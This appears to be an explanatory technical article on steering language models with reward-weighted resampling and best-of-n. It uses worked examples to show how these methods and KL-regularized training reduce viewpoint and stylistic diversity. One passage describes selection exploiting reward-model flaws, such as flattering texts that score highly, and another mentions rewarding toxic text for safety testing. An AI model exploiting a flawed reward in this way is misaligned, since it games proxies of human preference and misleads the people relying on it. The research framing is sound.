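# Diversity loss when language model outputs are steered by reward-weighted resampling

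## How reward-weighted resampling steers a language model

Reward-weighted resampling steers a language model without retraining it. The model writes several candidate texts in parallel while a program scores them with a reward, copies the ones that score well, drops others, and repeats this until the texts are complete. This raises the typical score of the output but may also narrow its range of viewpoints and styles. Such narrowing matters to anyone who accepts value pluralism, the view that there are several legitimate values or outlooks that cannot be reduced to one ranking.

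### Language models, rewards and inference time

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A sampler draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a finished text y, written p0(y), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probabilities of all possible texts form the base distribution, which describes how often the model writes each text without steering.

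A reward is a function r(y) that assigns a number to a text y. For code, it can be the result of running tests. To steer a model toward sad text, it can be a small neural network that rates how sad a phrase is, as in the blog post *Steering Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. For conversation, it is usually a reward model, which developers train to predict which of two texts a human prefers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that such a model is always a proxy for human preferences. A process reward model scores unfinished text, for instance by rating each step of a mathematical solution as it appears.

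The common way to use a reward is to fine-tune the model with reinforcement learning, which changes its internal weights until high-reward text becomes more likely. In *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026) object that this takes a lot of computation, tends towards mode collapse (the model falls back on a few kinds of output) and ties the model to a single reward. Steering at inference time, while the model is writing, leaves the weights unchanged, so an operator can switch rewards between requests. Each request then takes more computation, because the model has to generate many texts instead of one and a scorer has to run alongside it.

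Steering can greatly improve a model's accuracy. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a sampler on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using the competition problems of the MATH500 benchmark. The model solved 49.8% of the problems without steering and 79.0% with it. A version fine-tuned on mathematics by reinforcement learning solved 74.0%.

### One run with four particles

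The standard algorithm is sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), also known as particle filtering. It keeps N candidate texts, called particles. A run is one complete execution, from N empty texts to N finished ones. The example below uses N = 4, the blog post's prompt "When the prince came home, he saw", and a reward for sadness. Its openings and scores are made up.

At the start of each round, the model adds a stretch of text to each particle. It samples each stretch independently, so the four texts differ. A stretch can be a single token or much longer. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues used blocks of 64 tokens for code and 512 for mathematics.

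Next comes the weighting. Every particle has a weight w, which starts out equal for all, and the sampler updates it by the rule

w(t) = w(t−1) × V(text after round t) / V(text after round t−1).

V is the prefix score, a positive number that estimates how promising an unfinished text is. For a finished text, it equals exp(r(y)/β), where β is the temperature of the tilt. A smaller β gives the reward more influence. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, give this form of the update for the case where the unsteered model generates the extensions. If another model generates them, the weight needs a further factor to correct for the difference between the two models.

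| Particle | Opening | V after round 1 | Normalized weight | V after round 2 | Normalized weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | his family weeping | 4 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.75 |
| 2 | an empty stable | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | a bag of jewels | 1 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | the old cook | 1 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.125 |

The sampler then checks whether the weights have become too uneven. The usual gauge is the effective sample size,

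ESS = 1 / (W1² + W2² + … + WN²),

where the W are the weights after division by their sum. It equals N when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle holds all the weight. In the example it is 2.91 after the first round and 1.71 after the second. With a threshold of N/2 = 2, the sampler leaves the particles alone after round 1 and resamples after round 2. The reason for waiting, according to *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019), is that resampling adds random error of its own, which is wasted when the weights are still fairly even.

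Resampling draws four new particles from the old four, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. On average, particle 1 gets three copies, particle 4 gets half a copy, and particles 2 and 3 get a quarter of a copy each. One likely outcome is three copies of particle 1 and one of particle 4, which eliminates particles 2 and 3, and with them the stable and the jewels, for the rest of the run. All weights then return to 1/4. The three copies of particle 1 have identical openings and begin to differ only at the next extension.

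At this point the ESS is 4, its maximum, although only two different texts are left. The formula uses only the weights, not the particles, a drawback that *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) also notes. So a high ESS is not evidence that a run still contains different answers.

Suppose the third round finishes the texts. The three copies of particle 1, which stood at V = 12, end at 12, 24 and 6, and the copy of particle 4 goes from 2 to 4. The ratios of new V to old are 1, 2, 0.5 and 2, so the story about the cook carries as much weight as the best story about the family, even though its V is one sixth as large. This is correct because the resampling already accounted for particle 4's lower score by giving it one copy and particle 1 three.

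If the user wants one text, the sampler draws it from the four in proportion to their final weights, as Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) do in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. If the user wants all four, the sampler either returns them with their weights or resamples once more and returns four equally weighted texts.

### Best-of-n: one selection at the end

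Best-of-n is the simplest method related to SMC. It generates n complete texts independently, without copying or dropping any along the way, then computes the reward of each and returns the one with the highest.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) makes the connection exact. In the soft version, the last step draws one of the n texts with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β) instead of always taking the one with the highest reward. SMC does the same if it resamples only after the texts are complete. As β goes to zero, soft best-of-n becomes ordinary best-of-n.

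Selecting among candidates during generation can steer a model much more strongly than selecting only at the end, for the same number of candidates. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues tested this on a diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked text and fills it in over many passes instead of writing from left to right. They rewarded toxic text because a classifier can easily measure toxicity. The toxicity rate was 0.3% without steering, 2.2% with best-of-n and 25% with basic SMC using four particles. The experiment measured toxicity, which is a property of a text's tone, but did not record which opinions the texts expressed.

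### The distribution that steering aims at

With enough particles, SMC as described above produces texts in the proportions of the tilted target,

p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first factor is the unsteered model and the second is the reward's pull. If one text has a reward one point higher than another, its odds against the other grow by a factor of about 2.7 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.5 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. A text to which the base model gives probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. (Notation varies between papers: Zhao and colleagues write exp(βr), so their β is the inverse of this one.)

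The prefix scores V guide the search but do not appear in the formula. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), which applies the method to small models, treats them as a design choice. As long as a prefix gets score zero only when all its completions would too, changing V affects how well a finite number of particles approximates the target but does not change the target. The ideal V for an unfinished text is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over everything the base model might write next. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a real model, so samplers use learned or estimated substitutes.

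The same target appears in fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning that maximizes the reward alone has a degenerate solution, as Korbak and colleagues show: a model that puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the original model and maximize

average reward − β × KL(new model, p0).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The exact optimum of this KL-regularized objective is the tilted target, with the same β. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the formula for rewards based on human preferences and for rewards that a program can verify. Fine-tuning trains a new model to approximate the target, while SMC draws samples that approximate the target without changing the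 model.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target distribution from approximating it. Either step can reduce variety on its own. The reward weighting can favour one kind of text even if the sampling is perfect, and an imperfect sampler can lose kinds of text that the target keeps.

The number of candidates needed for a good approximation depends heavily on β. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence between the target and the soft procedure's output is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. With β = 1 and n = 16, this bound is about 0.017, but guaranteeing the same bound at β = 0.2 requires more than 2,100 candidates. Ordinary best-of-n has no β to adjust, so it has no such guarantee at a fixed n.

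### First uses on language models

Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, brought particle filters, which date from the early 1990s, to large language models as a way to enforce constraints. Their resampling rule draws without replacement to limit duplication. One of their examples forbids words of more than five letters. If a token is blocked only once it breaks the rule, the model can begin a word with "infl" but cannot complete it as "inflation", and the sentence gets stuck. A particle filter drops such dead ends and continues from particles that can still be extended within the constraint.

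A year later Zhao and colleagues trained neural networks to compute the prefix scores. They used the method to elicit undesirable outputs for safety testing, to write reviews with a chosen sentiment and to fill gaps in text.

*A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) applies reward-weighted resampling to mathematical reasoning. Each particle is a partial solution to a problem, and a process reward model scores it after every step. The sampler resamples at every step, without an ESS check, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the current score. Because every step's score affects the resampling, the sampler favors solutions with a high sum of scores along the way, not just a high final score. The sad-story post also uses this variant of the tilted target. With a budget of 64 solutions per problem, a one-billion-parameter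 Llama model solved 59.6% of MATH500, compared with 46.6% using best-of-n and 26.8% in a single attempt.

### Variety within a run and across runs

Papers on these methods discuss different kinds of diversity, so claims that seem to conflict can both be right. Lew and colleagues write that sampling gives more diverse completions "across runs" than beam search, a method that searches for the most probable text. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues warn that resampling can reduce the diversity of the particles.

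Within-run variety is how much the N texts in one run differ from each other. Across-run variety is how much the single texts returned by many separate runs differ from each other. Either can be high while the other is low. A sampler might end each run with N near-copies of a single text, but that text might differ from run to run. Another sampler might end every run with varied texts but always return the same kind of text.

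Someone who asks a chatbot a question and reads one answer never sees the other particles, so they can't tell how varied the run was. When people use a chatbot this way, variety for the public as a whole depends on whether different people still get different answers. Someone who asks for sixteen drafts, or who wants to survey the positions on an issue, reads the whole run and needs variety within it. If the sixteen drafts are nearly identical, it doesn't help this user that another user's run would have produced different ones.

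Texts can also differ in wording, in style (tone, length and form), and in viewpoint, which is the position a text takes. Sixteen answers may have almost no phrases in common and all support the same policy, or they may support opposing policies in the same even tone and bulleted format. The mathematics and code experiments above count correct solutions, so their success rates don't measure how many viewpoints remain after steering.

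Suppose an unsteered model, asked whether voting should be compulsory, takes view A 50% of the time, view B 30% and view C 20%. Each percentage is the total probability of many texts that differ in wording and style but take the same position. Two people who each ask once get different views 62% of the time. A user who asks for sixteen independent answers can expect about eight for A, five for B and three for C, and has a 97% chance of seeing all three views at least once. With four answers that chance is 36%, so a small set often misses a view even when no reward is involved.

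## How much variety the reward removes even with perfect sampling

With unlimited particles, the sampler would draw exactly from its target distribution, which is the unsteered model's distribution reweighted by exp(r(y)/β). Any loss of variety relative to the unsteered model would then be due to the reward. A real run has few particles, so it also loses some texts by chance.

### The odds of two texts

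Dividing one text's probability under the tilted target by another's cancels the constant Z and leaves

odds of y1 against y2 = [p0(y1) / p0(y2)] × exp((r(y1) − r(y2)) / β).

The first factor is the odds under the unsteered model, and the second depends only on the reward gap and β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) draws two consequences from this formula.

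Small differences in reward become large differences in probability because the reward gap is in an exponent. For example, two texts that the base model writes equally often might have rewards 0.1 apart. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting in reinforcement learning, the higher-reward text becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

If the rewards are equal, the second factor is 1 and the odds stay at their base value for every β. Many mathematics rewards give 1 to a correct solution and 0 to a wrong one. Lowering β then removes wrong solutions but doesn't change the odds between a rare correct method and a common one.

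### The voting example with a reward

In the compulsory voting example, 50% of the unsteered model's texts support view A, 30% support B and 20% support C. If every text for A has reward 1, every text for B 0.5 and every text for C 0, then at β = 1 the weights are 0.5 × 2.718 = 1.359, 0.3 × 1.649 = 0.495 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Dividing by their sum gives shares of about 66%, 24% and 10%.

The effective number of views summarizes variety as the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ s ln s), where s runs over the shares. It equals 3 if the three views are equally common and 1 if only one is left. The last column of the table measures variety across runs directly, as the chance that two people who each ask once get different views.

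| Steering | A | B | C | Effective number of views | Two users get different views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.8 | 62% |
| Reward favours A, β = 1 | 66% | 24% | 10% | 2.3 | 49% |
| Reward favours A, β = 0.25 | 92% | 7% | 1% | 1.4 | 15% |
| Reward favours C, β = 1 | 33% | 32% | 35% | 3.0 | 67% |
| Reward favours C, β = 0.25 | 4% | 16% | 80% | 1.8 | 33% |

If a user asks for sixteen drafts and the reward favors A, the chance that at least one draft argues for C drops from 97% to 10% at β = 0.25.

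The fourth row reverses the rewards, so that C gets 1 and A gets 0. The reward now favours the view that the base model produces less often, and the views come out almost even. Steering can therefore increase variety, at least up to the point where two texts become equally likely. By the odds formula, this happens when their reward gap equals β times the difference in their log base probabilities. For A and C, that is at β = 1 / ln(0.5/0.2), or about 1.09. With a larger β, A is still more likely than C, and with a much smaller β, C dominates, as in the last row.

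GX-Chen and colleagues checked this condition in a simulation with 100 possible outputs, two of which had higher rewards than the rest (0.75 and 1). The formula predicted that the trained model's preference would flip from the more common of these two outputs to the higher-reward one at β ≈ 0.132, and in the simulation it flipped between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

### Rewards that vary within a view

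Any real reward gives different scores to texts that take the same position, since some essays for A are clumsy and some for C are excellent. A view's share of the tilted target is proportional to its base share times the average of exp(r(y)/β) over its texts. This average depends more on the best-scoring texts than on typical ones.

If a reward gives 1 to 80% of the texts for A, 60% of those for B and 40% of those for C, and 0 to the rest, the shares at β = 0.25 are about 60%, 27% and 12%, or 2.5 effective views. If every text instead got its view's average score (0.8, 0.6 or 0.4), the same β would give 74%, 20% and 6%, or 2.0 effective views. The average gap between the views is the same in both cases, but the first reward removes less variety because every view has some texts with the top score. Lowering β further barely changes the shares under the first reward, because in the limit the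 target contains only accepted texts, and 12% of those argue for C.

Overlap does not always help, though. If scores spread around each view's average in the same way, the spread multiplies all three weights by the same factor, so the shares match those in the table however much the scores overlap. To be protected under the tilted target, a minority view needs a supply of texts that score about as well as the majority's best.

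The reward can also reduce variety in style within each view. Suppose half the texts for each view use bullet points, and bullet points add 0.5 to the reward whatever the view. At β = 0.25 this bonus multiplies the odds of bullet points by 7.4, so 88% of the output has them. The shares of A, B and C are the same as they would be without the bonus, so counting viewpoints would not detect this narrowing.

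### What best-of-n returns

The probability that best-of-n returns a given text y also has an exact formula. Let F(y) be the probability that a text from the base model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that if no two texts have the same reward, best-of-n returns y with probability F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n. The first term is the probability that all n candidates score no higher than y, and the second is the probability that they all score strictly lower.

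The same reasoning applies to whole views. With n = 4 and the original rewards, the procedure returns A if at least one candidate argues for it, which has probability 1 − 0.5⁴ = 93.8%. It returns C only if all four candidates argue for C, which has probability 0.2⁴ = 0.2%. It returns B 6.1% of the time. That makes 1.3 effective views, slightly fewer than the tilt leaves at β = 0.25. The candidates within a run are still independent draws from the base model, so they are as varied as before, but variety across runs falls because each user sees only the winner.

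Best-of-n depends only on the ranking of the rewards, not on the size of the gaps between them. Rewards of 1, 0.999 and 0.998 would produce the same 93.8%, whereas a tilt at β = 1 would hardly change the base shares. A reward that scores views almost equally can still eliminate the lower-ranked ones if the small differences are consistent.

This effect weakens only when the rewards for different views overlap. Suppose the rewards for A are spread evenly from 0 to 2, those for B from −0.5 to 1.5, and those for C from −1 to 1. The averages are still 1, 0.5 and 0, but best-of-4 now returns A about 75% of the time, B about 20% and C about 4%. The tilted target does not change because of the cancellation described above.

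Papers on best-of-n usually report how far it moves from the base model by the formula

log n − (n − 1)/n,

with the natural logarithm. Many of them treated this as the exact KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound. In their counterexample there are two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. For long texts the bound is nearly exact, because the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the single most likely text.

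For n = 4 the bound is 0.64, and the true value in the voting example is 0.48. Grouping texts into views cannot increase a KL divergence, so the bound also limits how far the view shares can move. But this limit is loose, because removing B and C entirely gives a divergence of only 0.69, which is within the bound once n reaches 5.

The divergence also doesn't show which direction the output moved. At β = 1, the tilt that favours A has a divergence of 0.06 from the base model and reduces the effective number of views, while the tilt that favours C has a larger divergence, 0.08, and increases it. If a reward ranks long essays by their prose rhythm alone, best-of-4 has a divergence of about 0.64, but the views stay at 50%, 30% and 20%.

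Reversing the two distributions gives the forward KL divergence, which is more sensitive to texts that the base model writes but the steered model rarely returns. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds it by n − 1 − log n. At n = 64 this bound is about 59, compared with 3.2 for the usual direction. Best-of-n can therefore have a modest KL divergence in the usual direction and still lose many rare texts.

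### An objective that asks for few answers

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective itself causes the loss of diversity in reinforcement learning, which researchers have often treated as a training failure to be fixed with more exploration or a better optimizer. The optimum of the KL-regularized objective is the tilted target, which has nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring answers when β is small and rewards are unequal, and keeps the base model's imbalance when rewards are equal. In the 2026 conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, they add that this holds regardless of the optimization algorithm. By the same logic, it holds for SMC, which has the same target.

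Their remedy changes the reward. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) needs a threshold τ above which a text counts as good. Among the good texts it picks the one the base model finds most likely, the anchor z, and it replaces the reward of every good text y by

r(z) + β (log p0(z) − log p0(y)).

Rarer good texts get larger bonuses, which exactly offset their lower base probabilities, so all good texts end up equally likely. Texts below the threshold keep their original reward.

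The voting example shows the effect if each view is treated as a single text. With τ = 0.5, A and B count as good, and at β = 0.25 they get 49.8% each while C gets 0.4%. With τ = 0, all three get a third. The views that remain therefore depend on a threshold that someone has to choose.

MARA equalizes the probabilities of acceptable texts, but a real view can be expressed in many texts. A view that the model can express in a thousand acceptable ways therefore becomes a hundred times as likely as a view with ten acceptable phrasings. The correction also relies on sampling in proportion to the weights, because best-of-n with the corrected reward would always return the least likely of the good candidates.

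GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA in training. In the simplest task, Qwen2.5-3B had to produce a random integer, 1 or 2, and received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With ordinary KL-regularized training, all but one run across a range of β values ended with a single answer, usually 1, which was more likely under the base model. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. The training target explains only part of the collapse under ordinary training. When the rewards are equal, the exact optimum keeps the base model's odds of 1 against 2, so a run that ends with only 2s has not reached that optimum.

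The second task is closer to ordinary chatbot use. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a reward model, then generated ten answers to each prompt in a separate test set and counted the distinct kinds of answer. A second reward model, not used in training, judged quality. GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Model | Quality score | Distinct kinds among ten answers | Semantic diversity |
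|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

Ordinary training removed very little variety here. The number of distinct kinds of answer fell by at most 0.13, well within a standard error of about 0.25, although the average distance in meaning between answers shrank by an eighth. These changes are far smaller than odds of 10^43 would suggest. Real training runs usually stop long before they reach the optimum, so the theory describes the direction of training more than its final result. MARA with the forward KL penalty produced 0.6 more kinds than the base model, a difference of a little under two standard errors, but did not restore the lost distance in meaning.

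The third task, designing drug molecules, supports the worry that equalizing single outputs may not produce more kinds of good output. In one of its two versions, MARA found more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method, 6,834 against 6,569, but the number of structurally distant groups fell from 67 to 59, with standard deviations of 3 and 8. In the other version, the two methods found nearly the same number of groups. None of the three tasks sorted answers by viewpoint or used resampling.

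### Does the KL penalty prevent collapse?

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula. They present a proof meant to show that KL and entropy regularization prevent mode collapse. If the base model gives every output some probability, then so does the tilted target, because an exponential is never zero. They conclude that the trained model cannot collapse to a few outputs.

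The proof is correct, but it only rules out a probability of exactly zero. At β = 0.05, the voting example gives C a share of less than one in a billion, so nobody who uses the model will ever read a text for C, even though the distribution has full support. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates on the best-scoring outputs as the temperature goes to zero. GX-Chen and colleagues do not show that every KL-regularized target is narrow. At β = 1, the voting example keeps 2.3 of its 2.8 effective views. The penalty preserves variety when β is large relative to the reward gaps between views, so a formula that omits those gaps can't determine how much variety a particular model keeps.

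*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that, in training, maximizing average reward pushes the model toward collapse. The KL term only counteracts this, so developers have to tune it carefully. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing it. Without a KL term, outcomes then appear in proportion to their rewards. In the voting example, that would mean two thirds A, one third B and no C, since C's reward is zero.

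A further disagreement concerns the form of the penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the usual KL direction, which has a reputation for settling on a few modes, and recommends other divergences. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that both directions can give broad or narrow targets, and that the strength of the penalty matters more than its type. They derive the optimum for the forward direction,

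β p0(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the voting example at β = 0.05 this gives about 96%, 3% and 1%. A dominates under either penalty, which supports GX-Chen and colleagues. But the forward penalty leaves C at one text in a hundred, so a user who asks for many drafts could still find it. The two scales of β are not strictly comparable, yet the shapes differ: under the forward penalty C's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β, and under the usual one it shrinks exponentially. An SMC sampler could aim at the forward target by changing its final weights.

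Removing the KL term, which anchors the model to the base model, does not solve the problem either. *SAGE*, a training method for reasoning models, reshapes the term instead, on the grounds that it can concentrate learning on strategies the model already prefers, but that dropping it lets the model exploit flaws in the reward.

### More candidates with an imperfect reward

A learned reward model makes mistakes, which the discussion so far has ignored, and harder selection exposes them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, distinguish the reward model's score from a true reward that the system cannot observe. They assume that the two agree well on average over texts from the base model. The score can still be badly wrong on rare texts, and best-of-n selects texts with unusually high scores.

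Suppose 1% of the base model's texts share a flaw, such as a flattering tone, that earns them the top score. Best-of-n returns a flawed text whenever its n samples include at least one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 4% for n = 4, 47% for n = 64 and 92% for n = 256. As n grows, the outputs increasingly share the flaw and express whichever views are found in the flawed texts.

Huang and colleagues observed the corresponding decline in quality on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. As n grew, accuracy first rose above that of the base model and then fell, while the reward model's score kept climbing. They measured correctness, so the experiment does not show whether the solutions became less varied. Evidence of narrowing comes from image models. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* reports that training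 on a human-preference reward often yields images in a single style or with pervasive overexposure, and attributes this to biases in the reward model. Whether resampled texts converge on one viewpoint in the same way is untested.

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable true reward, and that its performance degrades once n passes a critical value. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead use the win rate, which is the probability that the returned text beats a fresh one from the base model, with ties counting half. They show that best-of-n is optimal by this measure if n is well chosen, though too large an n still hurts performance.

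A model can be optimal in this sense and never express a minority view. In the voting example, a model that always argues for A has a win rate of 75%, the highest possible, compared with 50% for the unsteered model. Producing any text that argues for B or C would lower its win rate.

Both papers propose variants that remain stable as n grows because they penalize outputs whose probability rises too far above its base value. Huang and colleagues measure that rise by the average ratio of new to base probability. This ratio is 100 for a model that writes only flawed texts, which made up 1% of the original output, and 2 for a model that writes only view A. Sriraman and Block penalize only the part of the rise beyond a chosen factor M, so if M is at least 2, a model that writes only view A is not penalized. These safeguards stop a rare flaw from taking over the output, but a majority view can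 displace the others with little or no penalty.

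## How repeated resampling eliminates alternatives by chance

A real run has perhaps 4, 16 or 64 particles, and each resampling step randomly selects which ones continue. A run can therefore lose a view that remains in the tilted target, even if that view has as high a reward as every other.

### Weight degeneracy and path degeneracy

Samplers resample to avoid weight degeneracy, in which one particle gathers nearly all the weight and the computation spent on the others hardly affects the result. Without resampling, each particle's weight is a product of one factor per round, so small advantages compound. If one particle's factor is 1.5 times another's in every round, its weight is about 3,300 times as large after twenty rounds. Koskela, Johansen and colleagues note in *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (2019) that without resampling, the variance of a sampler's estimates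 usually grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Weight also concentrates in multi-step reasoning with language models, where a few particles often acquire nearly all of it early in the run, according to *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025).

For the tilted target, the difference between weights is limited. The successive ratios of new V to old cancel, so a finished text's weight depends only on exp(r(y)/β). With rewards between 0 and 1, one text can outweigh another by a factor of at most about 55 at β = 0.25 and about 485 million at β = 0.05. If the sampler instead adds up a score for every step, as the mathematics sampler of Puri and colleagues does, the limit rises with the number of steps.

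Weight degeneracy leaves all N particles in place as independent draws from the base model, so a user who reads all of them still sees the base model's full variety.

Resampling keeps the weights even by dropping light particles and copying heavy ones, but repeated resampling causes path degeneracy, in which the surviving texts share their early part. Each particle at the end of the first round is a founder, and the particles that descend from it through copying are its lineage. Resampling can end lineages but can't start new ones, so after enough rounds all the surviving texts descend from a few founders or from one.

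*Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) describes a tradeoff for language models, in which resampling produces a less diverse set of texts that tends to represent the target better. This loss of diversity, like the random error that resampling adds, is a reason to resample only when the effective sample size (ESS) is low.

### The loss in a single resampling

Take N particles with equal weights and draw N replacements independently. Each draw misses a given particle with probability 1 − 1/N, so all N draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^N. The expected share of particles that survive is

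1 − (1 − 1/N)^N.

For N = 16, an average of 64.4% of lineages survive one resampling step, or 10.3 of 16. This share falls slightly towards 63.2% as N grows, so a larger set of particles loses about the same fraction. The quality of the texts plays no part in this loss because they all had the same weight.

When N particles are drawn with unequal weights, a lineage that holds a share W of the total weight survives with probability 1 − (1 − W)^N. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Keep the Lineages Alive* and add up the probabilities to get the expected number of survivors. In the four-particle story about the prince, the weights before resampling were 0.75, 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.125, so 1.9 lineages survive on average. In 32% of cases (0.75⁴), all four new particles are copies of the weeping family, which had the weight of 0.75.

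Other ways of drawing the copies lose fewer lineages. Systematic resampling lays the weights end to end along a line of length 1 and picks the particles at N evenly spaced points, starting from a random offset. In the prince example, it always makes three copies of the first particle and one copy of another, so exactly two lineages survive. With equal weights, every particle gets one copy. Jacob, Murray and Rubenthaler (2013), in *Path storage in the particle filter*, point out that systematic resampling would then avoid path degeneracy altogether.

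In practice, however, weights are rarely equal. Under systematic resampling, a particle whose expected number of copies is 0.3 disappears 70% of the time. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group as the lineage study, used systematic resampling on mathematics problems with an ordinary left-to-right model. On average, 32 particles ended as 13.0 distinct texts. The weights came from the model's own probabilities, not from a reward.

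### Drift over many rounds

In a run with equal weights and independent draws, any two of the N particles produced by a resampling have the same parent with probability 1/N. The probability that two particles descend from different founders therefore shrinks to (1 − 1/N)^t after t resamplings.

| Resamplings | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 94% | 98% |
| 5 | 24% | 72% | 92% |
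| 10 | 6% | 52% | 85% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 27.5% | 73% |
| 50 | under 0.01% | 4% | 46% |

The number of surviving lineages follows from a similar argument. On average, k different particles have N(1 − (1 − 1/N)^k) different parents. Starting with k = 16 and repeating the step gives 10.3 lineages after one resampling, then at most 7.8 after two, 4.7 after five, 3.0 after ten and 1.9 after twenty. (The later figures are upper limits because each step starts from an average, while the actual number varies from run to run.)

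In the voting example, where the base shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, two independent drafts disagree 62% of the time. If the reward scores all three views equally and each founder's opening determines which view its descendants take, two drafts from the same run of sixteen disagree only if they have different founders and those founders disagree. After twenty resamplings, two drafts have different founders 27.5% of the time, so they disagree 62% × 27.5% = 17% of the time.

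The minority view is the most likely to disappear. Sixteen independent drafts include at least one for C 97% of the time. After twenty resamplings, fewer than two lineages remain on average, and each had a 20% chance of starting with C, so fewer than 40% of runs still contain a draft for C. Even when the base model splits evenly between two views, more than half of the runs end with only one. Chance determines which one survives, because the reward favors neither.

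These figures assume equal weights, under which a sampler that resamples only when the ESS is low would never resample. A sampler that resamples at every step with independent draws drifts even then. Other samplers drift only when the weights become uneven, which can happen for reasons unrelated to viewpoint. A reward that is neutral about compulsory voting can still score one essay higher than another for its prose. If the better-written essay is copied three times, its view fills three places in the run.

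Koskela and colleagues give the rate for this case. With independent draws, the probability that two particles have the same parent is the sum of the squared weights, which is 1/ESS. Suppose sixteen particles resample each time the ESS has fallen to 8, and the differences in score are unrelated to lineage. After ten resamplings, the probability that two particles have different founders is (7/8)^10, or 26%, about the same as after twenty resamplings with equal weights. An ESS threshold makes resampling less frequent, but each resampling then merges more lineages.

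### Why a high effective sample size is no reassurance

Just before resampling, the effective sample size (ESS) predicts how quickly lineages are about to merge. Just after resampling, the ESS returns to N regardless of how many lineages have been lost.

The first proposition in *Keep the Lineages Alive* shows that no rule based only on the weights can detect that a run has lost its last alternative, because any set of N weights is compatible with any number of lineages from 1 to N. For example, sixteen founders of equal weight have an effective sample size (ESS) of 16. Independent resampling leaves the ESS at 16 but reduces the expected number of lineages from 16 to 10.3. Chopthin, a different resampling rule, would return the same sixteen particles unchanged, also with an ESS of 16.

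The direct remedy is to label each founder, pass the label on to its copies and count how many different labels remain. This needs no extra computation by the model, but the number of labels can differ from the number of different texts. Two founders get different labels even if their texts are identical, separate lineages can converge on the same finished text, and the descendants of one founder can diverge after the part they share. In one set of mathematics runs with sixteen particles, an average of 2.7 lineages survived and the finished outputs included 6.9 different texts. Someone would have to classify the texts to find out how many viewpoints remain.

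### How soon all particles share an ancestor

Statisticians studied this problem long before anyone applied particle filters to language models. Olsson and Rydén (2018) note in *Metropolising forward particle filtering backward sampling and Rao-Blackwellisation of Metropolised particle smoothers* that all the particles alive at the end typically descend from a single particle at any early enough step. Several theorems give estimates of how far back that common ancestor lies.

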